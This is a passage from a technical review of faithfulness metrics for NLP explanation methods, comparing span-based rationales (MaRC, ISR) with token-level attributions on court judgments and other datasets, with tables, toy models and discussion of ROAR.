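Namazov and colleagues suggest that MaRC also did better than ISR on F1-Comp because its rationales are longer. MaRC's individual spans are longer, but ISR's cover more text in total, and F1-Comp masks all of a method's spans at once.

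The comparison with token-level methods is harder to judge, because the study does not report how many tokens LIME, integrated gradients, attention and the others highlighted. It does report that a single ISR span could cover at most 2.5 per cent of a judgment, or about 108 tokens in an average one. If each token-level method highlighted only that much, MaRC highlighted almost five times as much text, but if each highlighted as much as ISR did in total, length explains none of MaRC's lead. The study does not report the random baseline's length either, so subtracting its score does not correct for length.

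On four datasets, Chrysostomou and Aletras compared rationales of a fixed length with rationales whose length ISR set, up to the same maximum. ISR's rationales averaged 15 or 16 per cent of the text instead of 20 on three datasets, and 7 per cent instead of 10 on medical abstracts. These shorter rationales had lower NormSuff in 42 of 48 combinations of dataset, scoring method and shape, usually by 10 to 20 per cent. A fivefold difference in length could therefore affect sufficiency a lot, although these texts were far shorter than court judgments.

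NormComp, by contrast, stayed the same or rose in 38 of the 48 combinations, because ISR had chosen each length based on the effect of removing the rationale. Selecting for this effect can compensate for a shorter rationale on NormComp, but not on NormSuff.

### The same methods at equal lengths

When Brinner and Zarrieß introduced MaRC, they compared it with other methods at equal explanation lengths. Each method ranked all the words in a film review. Brinner and Zarrieß then calculated raw sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top 5 per cent of words, the top 10 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent, and averaged the results over these 19 lengths. In 2025 they repeated the test on film reviews and on abstracts of papers about invasive species.

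Two of the methods in the table appear here for the first time. Occlusion masks five neighbouring tokens at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. Shapley value sampling adds words to an empty text in random order, records how much each word changes the output, and averages over 25 orders.

| Method | Film reviews, 2023: sufficiency | Film reviews, 2023: comprehensiveness | Film reviews, 2025: sufficiency | Film reviews, 2025: comprehensiveness | Abstracts, 2025: sufficiency | Abstracts, 2025: comprehensiveness |
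|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.028 | 0.518 | 0.036 | 0.478 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
| Occlusion | 0.022 | 0.415 | −0.021 | 0.569 | 0.078 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.048 | 0.528 | 0.049 | 0.484 | 0.030 | 0.538 |
| LIME | 0.047 | 0.496 | 0.005 | 0.603 | 0.097 | 0.406 |
| Shapley value sampling | below 0.02 | 0.728 | −0.029 | 0.827 | −0.012 | 0.587 |

Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness. The 2023 figures for integrated gradients come from adding up the scores within each token's embedding. Taking their norm instead gave much worse results, 0.122 and 0.274.

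MaRC's lead in comprehensiveness mostly disappears in the 2023 film-review test. On the court judgments, its NormComp was 0.32 above LIME's and 0.35 above that of integrated gradients. On the film reviews in 2023, it was 0.02 above LIME's and 0.01 below that of integrated gradients. These small gaps mean little, because LIME's comprehensiveness rose by about 0.11 and occlusion's by about 0.15 between the two film-review tests, although Brinner and Zarrieß describe the same settings for each method in both tests. Shapley value sampling, which scores words separately, beat MaRC on both measures in all three tests.

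The sufficiency results are less informative. Most of the scores in the table are close to zero, so a small share of the words was usually enough for the classifier to keep its confidence. This leaves little room for one method to beat another on sufficiency, the measure on which MaRC had its clearest lead on the court judgments.

These tests also differ from the court study in their texts, classifiers and normalisation, as well as in length. Brinner and Zarrieß had LIME mask short runs of tokens and gave it only 50 classifier runs per text, instead of its default of 5,000. MaRC was also at a disadvantage, because it searches for one good rationale and the test also uses its ranking at lengths it was not optimised for. A better test would have every method highlight as many tokens as MaRC did in each judgment and then recalculate the normalised scores.

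### ISR chooses what NormComp rewards

ISR keeps the candidate whose removal changes the classifier's output most, which is nearly the same as keeping the one with the highest NormComp. The court classifier has only two classes, so its confidence in one class determines the whole output. ISR measures the change in output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows as the confidence falls further below its original level. Among candidates that lower the confidence, ISR therefore returns the one with the highest NormComp, apart from ties.

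This selection can raise the average score even when all the scoring methods are equally good. Suppose that each of seven methods is equally likely to get any NormComp between 0 and 1 on a judgment, independently of the others. Each method would average 0.50, but keeping the highest of the seven scores on every judgment would give an average of 7/8, or about 0.88. If NormSuff is unrelated to NormComp, the same selection leaves the average NormSuff unchanged. Real scoring methods overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but ISR's results on the court judgments fit this pattern. Its NormComp was higher than that of every method it draws on, and its NormSuff was within their range.

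The same thing happened in the original experiments. The table compares fixed-length contiguous rationales from the best single scoring method with contiguous rationales for which ISR chose both the scoring method and the length.

| Dataset | NormSuff, best single method | NormSuff, ISR | NormComp, best single method | NormComp, ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
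| Reading comprehension | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| News articles | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

NormComp rose and NormSuff fell on all four datasets. Most of the fall in NormSuff came from the shorter lengths. When Chrysostomou and Aletras kept the length fixed and let ISR choose only the scoring method, NormSuff changed by no more than 0.04.

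A more thorough search strengthened the pattern. On the medical abstracts, when ISR tried lengths in steps of 5 per cent, its contiguous rationales averaged 8.4 per cent of the text, with a NormSuff of 0.84 and a NormComp of 0.62. When it tried every possible length, the average length fell to 6.1 per cent, NormSuff fell to 0.68 and NormComp rose to 0.70.

### Which part of MaRC earns its score?

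MaRC's objective has a sufficiency term, which corresponds to NormSuff, and a complement term, which corresponds to NormComp. In the court study, both terms used the predicted class, as the scores do.

Brinner and Zarrieß removed parts of the method one at a time and repeated the film-review test. The last column measures agreement with human highlights, counting a human span as found if a predicted span overlaps it closely enough.

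| Version of MaRC | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Agreement with human spans (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.028 | 0.518 | 0.163 |
| Without noise | 0.034 | 0.487 | 0.139 |
| Without the term favouring wide spans | 0.036 | 0.535 | 0.091 |
| Without the complement term | 0.052 | 0.304 | 0.123 |
| Without the sparsity term | 0.120 | 0.266 | 0.046 |

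Dropping MaRC's complement term, which resembles the comprehensiveness score, cut that score from 0.518 to 0.304. A random ranking scored 0.238 in the 2025 film-review test, so the term accounts for most of MaRC's advantage over random words on comprehensiveness. Sufficiency got only slightly worse without the term and remained far better than the random ranking's 0.227.

Dropping the term that favours wide spans raised comprehensiveness slightly, to 0.535, but cut agreement with human spans by almost half. This suggests that wide spans brought MaRC's highlights closer to human ones without improving comprehensiveness. However, this does not test MaRC without spans, because each word still shared some of its weight with its neighbours.

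The sparsity term mattered even more than the complement term, although neither score has a similar term. Without it, little in MaRC's objective favours hiding harmless words, so the mask ranks them poorly. MaRC's performance therefore does not come only from optimising terms that resemble the scores. Brinner and Zarrieß did not report a version without the sufficiency term, so there is no matching test for MaRC's large lead on NormSuff.

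Token-level methods can also benefit from resembling the score. Brinner and Zarrieß find Shapley value sampling's results unsurprising because the method adds words one after another and records the change, which is close to what the test does. They also say that giving high scores to a few important words scattered through a text is a very good strategy for sufficiency. Still, their trained classifier, which produces its own MaRC-style spans, had higher comprehensiveness than Shapley value sampling on both datasets, at 0.851 on the film reviews and 0.697 on the abstracts. The comparison is not exact because those scores describe a different classifier, but the scores show that spans can do very well at equal lengths when training optimises them for a similar goal.

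### Is optimising the score cheating?

A rationale that ISR or MaRC finds by searching can have a real effect on the classifier. If masking a span lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.40, the drop is the same however the span was found. If the score validly measures what the classifier relies on, searching for high-scoring text is a sensible way to explain the classifier.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, extend this argument by asking why anyone who accepts a score as the measure of a good explanation would use a method that does not maximise it. Their method ranks single words, using beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It builds the ranking from the most important word downwards and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740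 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME.

Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search had merely exploited the score. It did well on average on several other measures and was competitive in tests where the important words were known, and they found no strong evidence that it had exploited quirks of the classifier. The search doesn't favour neighbouring words, so optimisation can produce high scores without spans. MaRC's lead over LIME on the court judgments may therefore arise because MaRC optimises the score and LIME doesn't. Running the beam search on the judgments would be impractical, since a text of 4,300 tokens would need tens of millions of classifier runs even if the search kept only ten partial rankings.

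Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give a reason to distrust the scores. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. The researchers added a second model that detects whether an input is a whole document, a rationale alone or a document without its rationale. For whole documents, the classifier's output is unchanged. The combined system outputs full confidence in the predicted class for a rationale alone, and zero confidence in that class for a document without its rationale.

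On film reviews, this raised the raw comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored with the original classifier. Neither the highlighted words nor the predictions on whole reviews changed.

This trick shows that the scores depend on how a classifier treats incomplete texts, which is hard to predict from its behaviour on whole documents. A search for large effects may therefore find incomplete texts that an ordinary classifier happens to treat oddly. The trick is not evidence that MaRC or ISR gets its scores unfairly, because it changes the classifier and neither method ever does.

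Tests that use a separate model can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues examined EVAL-X, which trains an independent model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the label from the rationale. They chose words by how much more often each appeared in training documents with the predicted label than in the others, without looking at how the classifier had used them. The independent model was 83.7 per cent accurate with ten words per film review and 92.4 per cent with 100 words, which was almost the same as the original classifier on whole reviews. Words typical of a class can therefore do well in such a test even if the classifier being explained ignored them.

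Hsia and colleagues conclude that these scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, but they do not object to optimisation. In their view, a benchmark is meant to encourage people to improve their scores, and a good one lets them do so only by making real progress.

Whether a search finds real evidence or accidental quirks depends partly on the classifier. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues describe searches that optimise sufficiency and comprehensiveness directly, at set lengths and with equal computing budgets. Only one method in their comparison, a parallel local search, consistently beat trying random rationales and keeping the best. It beat the next best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues also recommend training the classifier on masked texts, but Namazov and colleagues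 do not report doing this before they calculated the normalised scores.

MaRC's noise partly guards against such quirks. If MaRC had mainly been exploiting odd inputs, removing the noise should have raised its comprehensiveness score, but the score fell from 0.518 to 0.487.

F1-Comp offers another check, because neither span method directly optimises the number of changed decisions. Both methods led the token-level methods on NormComp but not on F1-Comp. The check is weak, though, because F1-Comp uses the same masked texts.

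## What does choosing spans change when length is held equal?

At equal length, a span usually supports the classifier's prediction better than scattered tokens do, but removing the span weakens the prediction less. Chrysostomou and Aletras came closest to a controlled comparison. They built fixed-length rationales on four datasets, using both top-k and contiguous selection. Higher is better for both scores in the table.

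| Dataset | Rationale length | NormSuff, top-k | NormSuff, contiguous | NormComp, top-k | NormComp, contiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | about 4 words | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Reading comprehension | about 61 words | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| News articles | about 7 words | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Medical abstracts | about 36 words | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

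Spans were more sufficient and less comprehensive than tokens on three of the four datasets, but both results were reversed on the reading comprehension dataset. The gain in sufficiency was large only on the medical abstracts.

Each figure comes from the best scoring method for that shape, so two neighbouring figures may differ in scoring method as well as in shape. The pattern holds when ISR picks the scoring method for each text from the same six. For individual scoring methods, Chrysostomou and Aletras show the normalised scores only as bar charts, but for one set of runs they give the classifier's F1 after masking. The table shows F1 with the top-k tokens masked, then F1 with a span of the same length masked, and lower is better in both cases.

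| Scoring method | Film-review sentences | Reading comprehension | News articles | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 69.7 / 74.5 | 36.8 / 45.3 | 77.3 / 87.4 | 46.0 / 59.0 |
| Scaled attention | 72.1 / 76.1 | 38.6 / 43.3 | 79.9 / 87.3 | 36.0 / 59.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 83.5 / 83.7 | 46.6 / 45.1 | 88.5 / 88.7 | 71.7 / 74.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.5 / 82.9 | 51.0 / 44.8 | 88.0 / 89.4 | 72.0 / 75.5 |
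| Random | 84.3 / 84.8 | 60.0 / 46.0 | 90.6 / 90.6 | 76.3 / 78.4 |

With the same scoring method, masking the top-k tokens did more damage than masking a span of equal length in 13 of 16 comparisons. The difference was between 4 and 23 points for the two attention methods. The other two methods were often close to random, so choosing a span instead of separate tokens made little difference.

The random row also helps to explain why reading comprehension is the exception. Masking random scattered tokens left an F1 of 60.0, but masking a random span left only 46.0, and no scoring method chose a span that lowered F1 much further. Spans may therefore have a higher NormComp on this dataset only because masking about 61 consecutive words lowers F1 wherever they are in the text.

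### Why a span preserves more and removes less

Top-k selection has an advantage in removal tests because it always picks the tokens with the highest total score. If the scores reflect the effect of removing tokens, masking those tokens should affect the prediction at least as much as masking any span of the same length. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that their classifiers mostly rely on scattered parts of the text.

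This is not true of every text. On the film-review sentences, F1 was 64.0 when ISR could choose only top-k candidates and 59.9 when it could also choose spans. A larger set of candidates helps any search of this kind, but the lower F1 means that for some sentences, removing a span did more damage than removing the top-k tokens.

Sufficiency depends on whether the selected words still make sense together. One medical abstract in the study reports that scores in the treated group "also decreased significantly" compared with the control group. A 36-word span can contain the whole statement, including what decreased and in which group. The same number of scattered tokens might include "decreased" and "significantly" along with fragments of other sentences. The word "also" suggests that the abstract reports another decrease, which would remain if the span were removed.

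The normalised scores fit this explanation. On the medical abstracts, the spans preserved 0.85 of the classifier's confidence above the empty-input level, and the text outside them preserved 0.45 (1 minus their NormComp). Scattered tokens preserved 0.43, and the text outside them 0.20. If confidence added up across words, the two shares would total 1. For spans they total 1.30, so both parts of the abstract often contained enough evidence. For scattered tokens they total 0.63, so separating them from the rest of the text lost evidence that neither part could supply alone.

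These totals are rough. The two shares may come from different scoring methods. Confidence also levels off near 1, so half of the evidence can be enough to keep most of the confidence. A low total can also mean the classifier handles broken text badly.

### Redundancy, dependency and irrelevance

Carton and colleagues offer a way to find out how the words in a rationale work together. They remove a random share of the rationale's tokens, from none to all in steps of 5 per cent, and recalculate both normalised scores each time. Plotting the averages over several trials gives two fidelity curves, one for sufficiency and one for comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues interpret the curves as follows:

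| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity: every token contributes | falls fast | falls fast |
| Redundancy: tokens repeat the same evidence | falls slowly | falls fast |
| Irrelevance: many tokens contribute nothing | falls slowly | falls slowly |
| Dependency: tokens only work together | falls fast | falls slowly |

In "waste of time", for example, the three words depend on each other, so dropping one word from the rationale lowers NormSuff from 1 to 0 and leaves NormComp at 1. When a rationale contains two phrases that are each enough for full confidence, dropping one phrase lowers NormComp from 1 to 0 and leaves NormSuff at 1.

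Carton and colleagues drew these curves for human highlights on six datasets, using RoBERTa. In the three tasks that classify a single text (personal attacks, film-review sentences and full film reviews), the highlights were redundant, especially in the full reviews. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, annotators highlighted only one. The highlight scored 1.0 on sufficiency but 0.001 on comprehensiveness, because the other attack was enough for the classifier.

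The other three tasks compare a text with a question, a claim or a second sentence. Sufficiency fell fast in all three. In two of them comprehensiveness fell slowly, and that combination indicates dependency. In FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, both curves fell fast. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevance, but under their own scheme it indicates brevity. They contrast FEVER, where each highlight is one continuous passage, with the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, where annotators marked two to four sentences that readers need to combine.

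A span should therefore do well on sufficiency when the words that depend on each other are next to each other, and badly when they are far apart, as in MultiRC, where even the best spans had a NormSuff of only 0.07. Even a short distance can be a problem. In one FEVER example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The highlight left out the album's title, which was in the sentence before the release date, and had a sufficiency of 0.005.

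When a text repeats its evidence in several places, one span can be sufficient but can't be comprehensive, while scattered tokens can cover more of the copies. In classification of long single texts, spans should therefore score better on sufficiency and scattered tokens on comprehensiveness. Six datasets are too few to establish this as a rule about types of task, as Carton and colleagues acknowledge. Their curves also describe what people highlighted, which may not be what a classifier uses.

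### Several spans instead of one

An explanation made of several spans can cover evidence in more than one place. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of spans on two tasks that compare texts, taking one span from each text. The tasks were FEVER and SNLI, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the span pairs with token pairs and single tokens, using three scoring techniques (Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients) on BERT and on BART, another pretrained language model, for 12 comparisons in total.

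To build the span pairs, Sun and colleagues scored every pair of tokens across the two texts. They then treated the scores as links in a network and used the Louvain algorithm to find densely linked groups. Neighbouring tokens in a group formed spans, and the researchers scored each span pair by averaging the scores of the token pairs inside it. To keep length equal, they counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs and gave the other explanations the same number. They measured how often the predicted class changed rather than how far the confidence moved.

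Single tokens scored highest on comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons and token pairs in the other five, so span pairs never came first. On sufficiency, span pairs came first in seven and single tokens in three. The same trade-off appears in Chrysostomou and Aletras's results, which used different tasks, models and ways of building spans.

Sun and colleagues attribute the sufficiency of span pairs to their coherence. But on FEVER, the selected span pairs did not reliably beat random span pairs on sufficiency, while single tokens consistently beat random tokens. Some of the span pairs' advantage may therefore come from giving the classifier unbroken text, whether or not that text mattered. Unbroken text may also raise agreement with human annotations. With BERT on FEVER, random span pairs had an average precision of 67.5 per cent, compared with 57 to 61 per cent for the three single-token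 techniques.

In nine of the 12 comparisons, span pairs were also the most helpful to a second model trained to predict the first model's outputs, by up to 7.9 F1 points. This test measures how much an explanation helps in guessing the output, and an unfaithful explanation can help too.

These experiments make contiguity an unlikely cause of the high NormComp scores on the human rights judgments. Contiguity tends to raise sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness, but ISR had a high NormComp of 0.62 and a NormSuff barely above random. MaRC scored highly on both. Contiguity could explain some of MaRC's lead on NormSuff but not its lead on NormComp, which may come from the term in MaRC's objective that resembles that score. In MaRC's ablation, dropping the term that favours wide spans slightly raised comprehensiveness, which is consistent with contiguity not being the cause of the NormComp lead.

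The comparison is limited because Chrysostomou and Aletras allowed only one span per text, while MaRC highlighted an average of 29 per judgment. Many spans can cover repeated evidence that a single span would miss, so choosing spans should reduce comprehensiveness less on the judgments. However, nothing in these results suggests that it would increase comprehensiveness.

### Do token-level methods point to the same phrases?

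Token-level methods often select different tokens as important, but those tokens may belong to the same phrase. If so, phrases would be a more reliable unit of explanation than tokens. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, using six attribution methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 9,842 sentence pairs from e-SNLI.

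They used a parser to divide each input into short grammatical units, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. The average input had 24.4 tokens and 15.3 of these units. For each method, they selected tokens that scored higher than both neighbours and above the input's average. A unit counted as selected if it contained at least one selected token.

Two methods shared about 22 per cent of the tokens that either had selected, and about 38 per cent of the phrases. These percentages follow from average overlap scores of 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. For each pair of methods, a token or phrase counted as 1 if both selected it and 0.5 if only one did, so the average runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

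Some of the difference comes from whether a method selects a noun or its determiner. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient selected the noun in 99 per cent of them, and in almost half of those cases input-times-gradient selected the determiner. When this happens, the two methods have no token in common, even though both selected the same phrase.

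Agreement by chance also rises when the units are larger. Kamp and colleagues estimate it at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. By that estimate the gain on phrases is real, but it assumes four selected tokens per input, and the methods selected between 4.5 and 7.3 on average. A stricter baseline in the same study shuffles each method's own scores and compares the result with the original. For Partition SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, this baseline was 0.56 for tokens and 0.64 for phrases, while the method's highest agreement with any other was 0.78 for tokens and 0.82 for phrases. Its lead over chance was thus 0.22 on tokens and 0.18 on phrases. None of the six methods had a larger lead on phrases than on tokens by this measure, and integrated gradients did not beat its baseline on either.

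The study therefore shows that some disagreements between methods are only about which word in a phrase to mark, but not that the methods agree more reliably on phrases than on tokens. Even strong agreement would be only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because similar methods can make the same mistake.

### Scoring groups of tokens

There is a mathematical argument for scoring groups of tokens, although it does not require the tokens to be neighbours. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how well a set of scores can predict the effect of every possible deletion. If S is the set of deleted features, the error is

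| f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ αᵢ |

where the sum covers every group i that has lost at least one feature, and αᵢ is the group's score. For ordinary attribution scores, each group is a single token. Insertion error is similar, but starts from an empty input and counts a group's score only when the whole group is present.

In the earlier example, "waste of time" adds c to the output only as a complete phrase. Each of the seven ways to delete one or more of its words therefore lowers the output by c. For deletion, the best token scores are c/2 each, which predict a fall of c/2 for deleting one word, c for two and 3c/2 for three, so the errors add up to 2c. For insertion, the best scores are zero for every word, because adding one or two of them to an empty text has no effect. No single set of token scores is best for both. One group containing all three words, with a score of c, predicts every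 deletion and insertion exactly.

You et al. prove that matching groups always achieve this for polynomials, which are sums of products of features. A polynomial needs at most one group for each set of interacting features. For single-feature scores, they calculated the smallest possible total error for products of 2 to 20 features and conjecture that it grows exponentially. In their fitted formula, the total grows by a factor of about 1.94 with each extra feature while the number of possible deletions doubles, so the average error per deletion falls slowly, from 0.29c in the three-word example to about 0.18c with 20 features.

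The groups must also match the interactions in the model. In "not good or funny", a classifier might combine "not" with "good" and, separately, "not" with "funny". The second group is not a continuous span, and the two groups share a word. Highlighting the whole phrase would include both groups but not distinguish them. You et al. note that errors remain when groups are misaligned or too few. A large language model may also have far more interactions than anyone could list.

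Their own system learns its groups during training. It forms up to 20 groups, each containing 20 per cent of the tokens, taken from anywhere in the text. A fixed classifier makes a prediction from each group, and the system adds up the weighted predictions. On MultiRC, the only text dataset they tested, its error rate was 36.6 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for the classifier on full texts. A single group chosen by RISE, which scores tokens by masking others at random, had the same error rate as their system. Single groups chosen by LIME and integrated gradients did worse, at 47.5 and 48.5 per cent. Using many groups brought no gain over the best single group, even though answering these questions requires combining several sentences.

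## Why might a retrained model miss removed spans less than removed tokens?

A retrained model may classify well without a span even if the span was a faithful explanation of the original classifier. Some of the masked tokens may be filler, useful words may remain elsewhere in the text, and the new model may learn from evidence that the original ignored. ROAR also requires a ranking of all the tokens, so it may not mask the spans a reader would see. Several of these mechanisms are compatible with Namazov and colleagues' hypothesis that MaRC and ISR depend more on whole spans than on single tokens.

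### Filler uses up the budget

ROAR masks the same share of every document for every method it compares, so each filler token ranked near the top takes the place of a token that might carry evidence. Span methods tend to rank some filler highly. In the court study, ISR's spans contain at least five tokens, so a single decisive token brings at least four others with it. If one token has a high score and its neighbours score zero, five of ISR's sliding five-token windows contain that token, and together they cover nine tokens. If ISR keeps and merges all five windows, eight of the nine highlighted tokens are filler.

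In the highlights that Namazov and colleagues print from the Russian case about a flat, 14 of the 25 spans include a paragraph number, as in "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". The original classifier may have reacted to these numbers, but they probably carry little information about whether the court found a violation, so a retrained classifier would lose little without them.

MaRC highlights filler because of its smoothing. In the earlier example, a word with a weight of 8 raised the mask values of its two neighbours to 0.74, although their own weights were −2. Suppose a distant word in the same text has the second-highest weight, 3. Its mask value is 0.50 because the negative weights around it lower it. A ranking by mask value puts both neighbours ahead of this word, so masking the top three tokens leaves it in place. MaRC can avoid this by narrowing the strongest word's influence, but its objective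 rewards wide influence.

Filler probably does the most harm at the start of a ROAR curve. In the tests by Madsen and colleagues, performance tended to drop most when they masked the first 10 or 20 per cent of tokens. They conclude that importance scores are best at ranking the most important tokens and become noisy further down the ranking.

### A toy model and three corpora

How much a new classifier loses also depends on what else the documents contain. In an invented example, a classifier chooses between two equally common classes. Every document contains a three-token phrase, three scattered words and filler. The phrase adds 1.8 to the log-odds of one class, but only when all three tokens are present. Each scattered word adds 0.5 to the log-odds of one class. An empty input gives each class a probability of 0.5.

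When the phrase and the scattered words point to the same class, the log-odds are 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3 and the confidence is 0.964. The span method highlights the phrase. The token-level method, the simplified version of LIME that masks half the tokens, gives each phrase token a quarter of the phrase's effect, or 0.45. The scattered words each get 0.50, so they rank first by absolute score.

| | Span method: the phrase | Token-level method: the three words |
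|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the rationale alone | 0.858 | 0.818 |
| Confidence without the rationale | 0.818 | 0.858 |
| NormSuff | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| NormComp | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The span scores higher than the words on both measures. In documents where the two point to different classes, the span scores 1 and the words score 0 on both measures after clipping, because the classifier predicts the span's class and the words count against that prediction. None of these figures depends on the documents' true labels.

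ROAR's result does depend on the labels. Suppose that the three words in a document always agree with each other, and that each new classifier makes the best possible use of the text that remains. The original classifier stays the same in all three of the following corpora:

| Corpus | Phrase is right | Words are right | New accuracy without the phrase | New accuracy without the words | Better under ROAR |
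|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% | Span |
| B | 80% | 95% | 95% | 80% | Tokens |
| C: as A, with a heading that repeats the phrase's evidence | 95% | 80% | 95% | 95% | Neither |

In corpus A, the classifier relies most on the cue that best predicts the label, so ROAR agrees with the normalised scores.

In corpus B, the classifier follows the phrase, which is the weaker cue, whenever the phrase and the words conflict. It is therefore right in only 80 per cent of documents, when following the words would have made it right in 95 per cent. The phrase still explains this classifier's behaviour better, but ROAR ranks the words higher because they contain more information about the label. Cai and colleagues point out that standard machine learning theory does not guarantee that a trained model uses all the relevant features according to their true importance. They name underfitting,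 where a model fails to learn some of the useful patterns in its data, as one source of the information left after masking. With an F1 of only 0.77, the court classifier could have failed to use much of the available evidence.

In corpus C, the original classifier ignores the heading, so no faithful explanation would highlight it. A new classifier can learn to use the heading once the phrase is gone. Masking the phrase then doesn't reduce accuracy, and ROAR can't distinguish the two explanations.

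Long legal documents probably resemble corpus C in this respect. The Russian case, for example, has a heading about eviction proceedings, and the paragraphs below it presumably describe the same dispute. Madsen and colleagues expect similar redundancy in film reviews, where one word often reveals the sentiment but most reviews are likely to contain many such words. On the diabetes records, the plain gradient and input-times-gradient looked faithful only with Recursive ROAR for both of their models. The same was true of integrated gradients for RoBERTa.

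MaRC's complement term partly protects it against evidence that survives elsewhere, because the term penalises any hidden text that still supports the prediction. But the term measures that support with the original classifier, so it does not lead MaRC to highlight evidence that this classifier ignores, such as the heading in corpus C.

The toy model compares two selections of words, and a span-level or token-level method could have made either one. Under the assumptions of the earlier phrase example, integrated gradients would give each phrase token 0.60 and LIME with default sampling would give each about 0.77, so both would pick the phrase. ROAR would then mask the same tokens for these two token-level methods as for the span method.

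### A larger budget can reverse the result

In corpus A, the span does better under ROAR when three tokens are masked, but the token-level ranking does better when six are masked. The token-level ranking selects the three words and then the three phrase tokens. Masking all six removes all the evidence, so a new classifier scores 50 per cent, which is chance. A method that must highlight one unbroken run of six tokens selects the phrase and three filler tokens. This leaves the three words in place, so accuracy stays at 80 per cent.

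A method that returns several spans could also cover the words, but it would need more text. ISR requires at least five tokens per span, so covering the phrase and three widely separated words takes 20 tokens instead of six. The curves of two methods can therefore cross, and which method looks better depends on the share of text masked.

Retraining tests also measure how informative a method's chosen features are on average across the dataset, and do not directly assess the explanation of any one input, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. If a phrase occurs in only 2 per cent of documents but decides the prediction in each of them, masking it can lower the accuracy of an ideal retrained classifier by at most two percentage points. Facts specific to one judgment may therefore have little effect on ROAR scores, even if they mattered a great deal to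 that prediction, while stock phrases that recur across judgments are more likely to have an effect.

### From spans to a ranking

The tokens ROAR masks also differ from those MaRC highlights. MaRC highlighted about 520 tokens in an average judgment of 4,300. If ROAR first masks 10 per cent of the text, or 430 tokens, at least 90 highlighted tokens remain. These will often be at the edges of spans, because smoothing makes mask values decrease with distance from a strong word. Masking 20 per cent, or 860 tokens, covers at least 340 tokens outside the spans. ROAR's result then depends on how MaRC ranks text that it scored as unimportant.

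The ranking is harder to define for ISR, because ISR scores windows of several tokens. Each token could take its span's score, but the order within the span would then be arbitrary. Or each token could keep its original score from the method that ISR selected for that judgment, but ROAR would then test a mixture of token-level rankings and might not remove whole spans together. Namazov and colleagues do not specify which rule they used.

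In their appendix, Namazov and colleagues describe two versions of ROAR, one that masks the tokens with the highest scores and one that masks those with the highest absolute scores. They expect the second to be more reliable when scores can be negative, but later say that they ranked tokens by positive scores and left the absolute version for future work. The published curves therefore appear to use positive scores. They chose positive scores because a rationale should support the prediction. They acknowledge that strongly negative tokens survive the first two or three rounds of masking, and that this may have made some methods look robust when most of the text was gone.

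This choice can change the result on corpus B. Suppose that the phrase and the words make their mistakes independently, so that they agree in 77 per cent of documents. In those documents, ranking by positive score still masks the words and leaves the phrase, which is right 99 per cent of the time there. In the other 23 per cent, the words count against the prediction, so their scores are negative and the phrase tokens are masked first. This leaves the words, which are right 83 per cent of the time there. A new classifier can use whichever cue is left and reach 95 per cent accuracy overall, compared with 80 per cent when tokens are ranked by absolute score. The token-level method then ties with the span method instead of beating it, although its scores have not changed.

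Cai and colleagues found a similar effect in images with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their integrated-gradients scores lowered accuracy from above the level for random removal to 6 per cent below it.

Switching to absolute scores would not change MaRC's ranking, but it could improve the results of methods with signed scores, such as LIME and integrated gradients. MaRC might then look worse by comparison, so the use of positive scores does not obviously explain its middling result.

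### On images, smooth maps do better

Retraining can also favour spans, because masking scattered tokens can greatly change a fixed classifier's output but leave enough of a phrase for a new classifier to learn from. In the toy model, the three tokens whose removal most affects the original classifier are one phrase token and two of the scattered words. Masking them lowers the log-odds from 3.3 to 0.5 and gives a NormComp of 0.74, compared with 0.32 for masking the whole phrase. But in corpus A, a new classifier can learn to recognise the phrase from its two remaining tokens, so accuracy stays at 95 per cent. Masking the whole phrase lowers it to 80 per cent.

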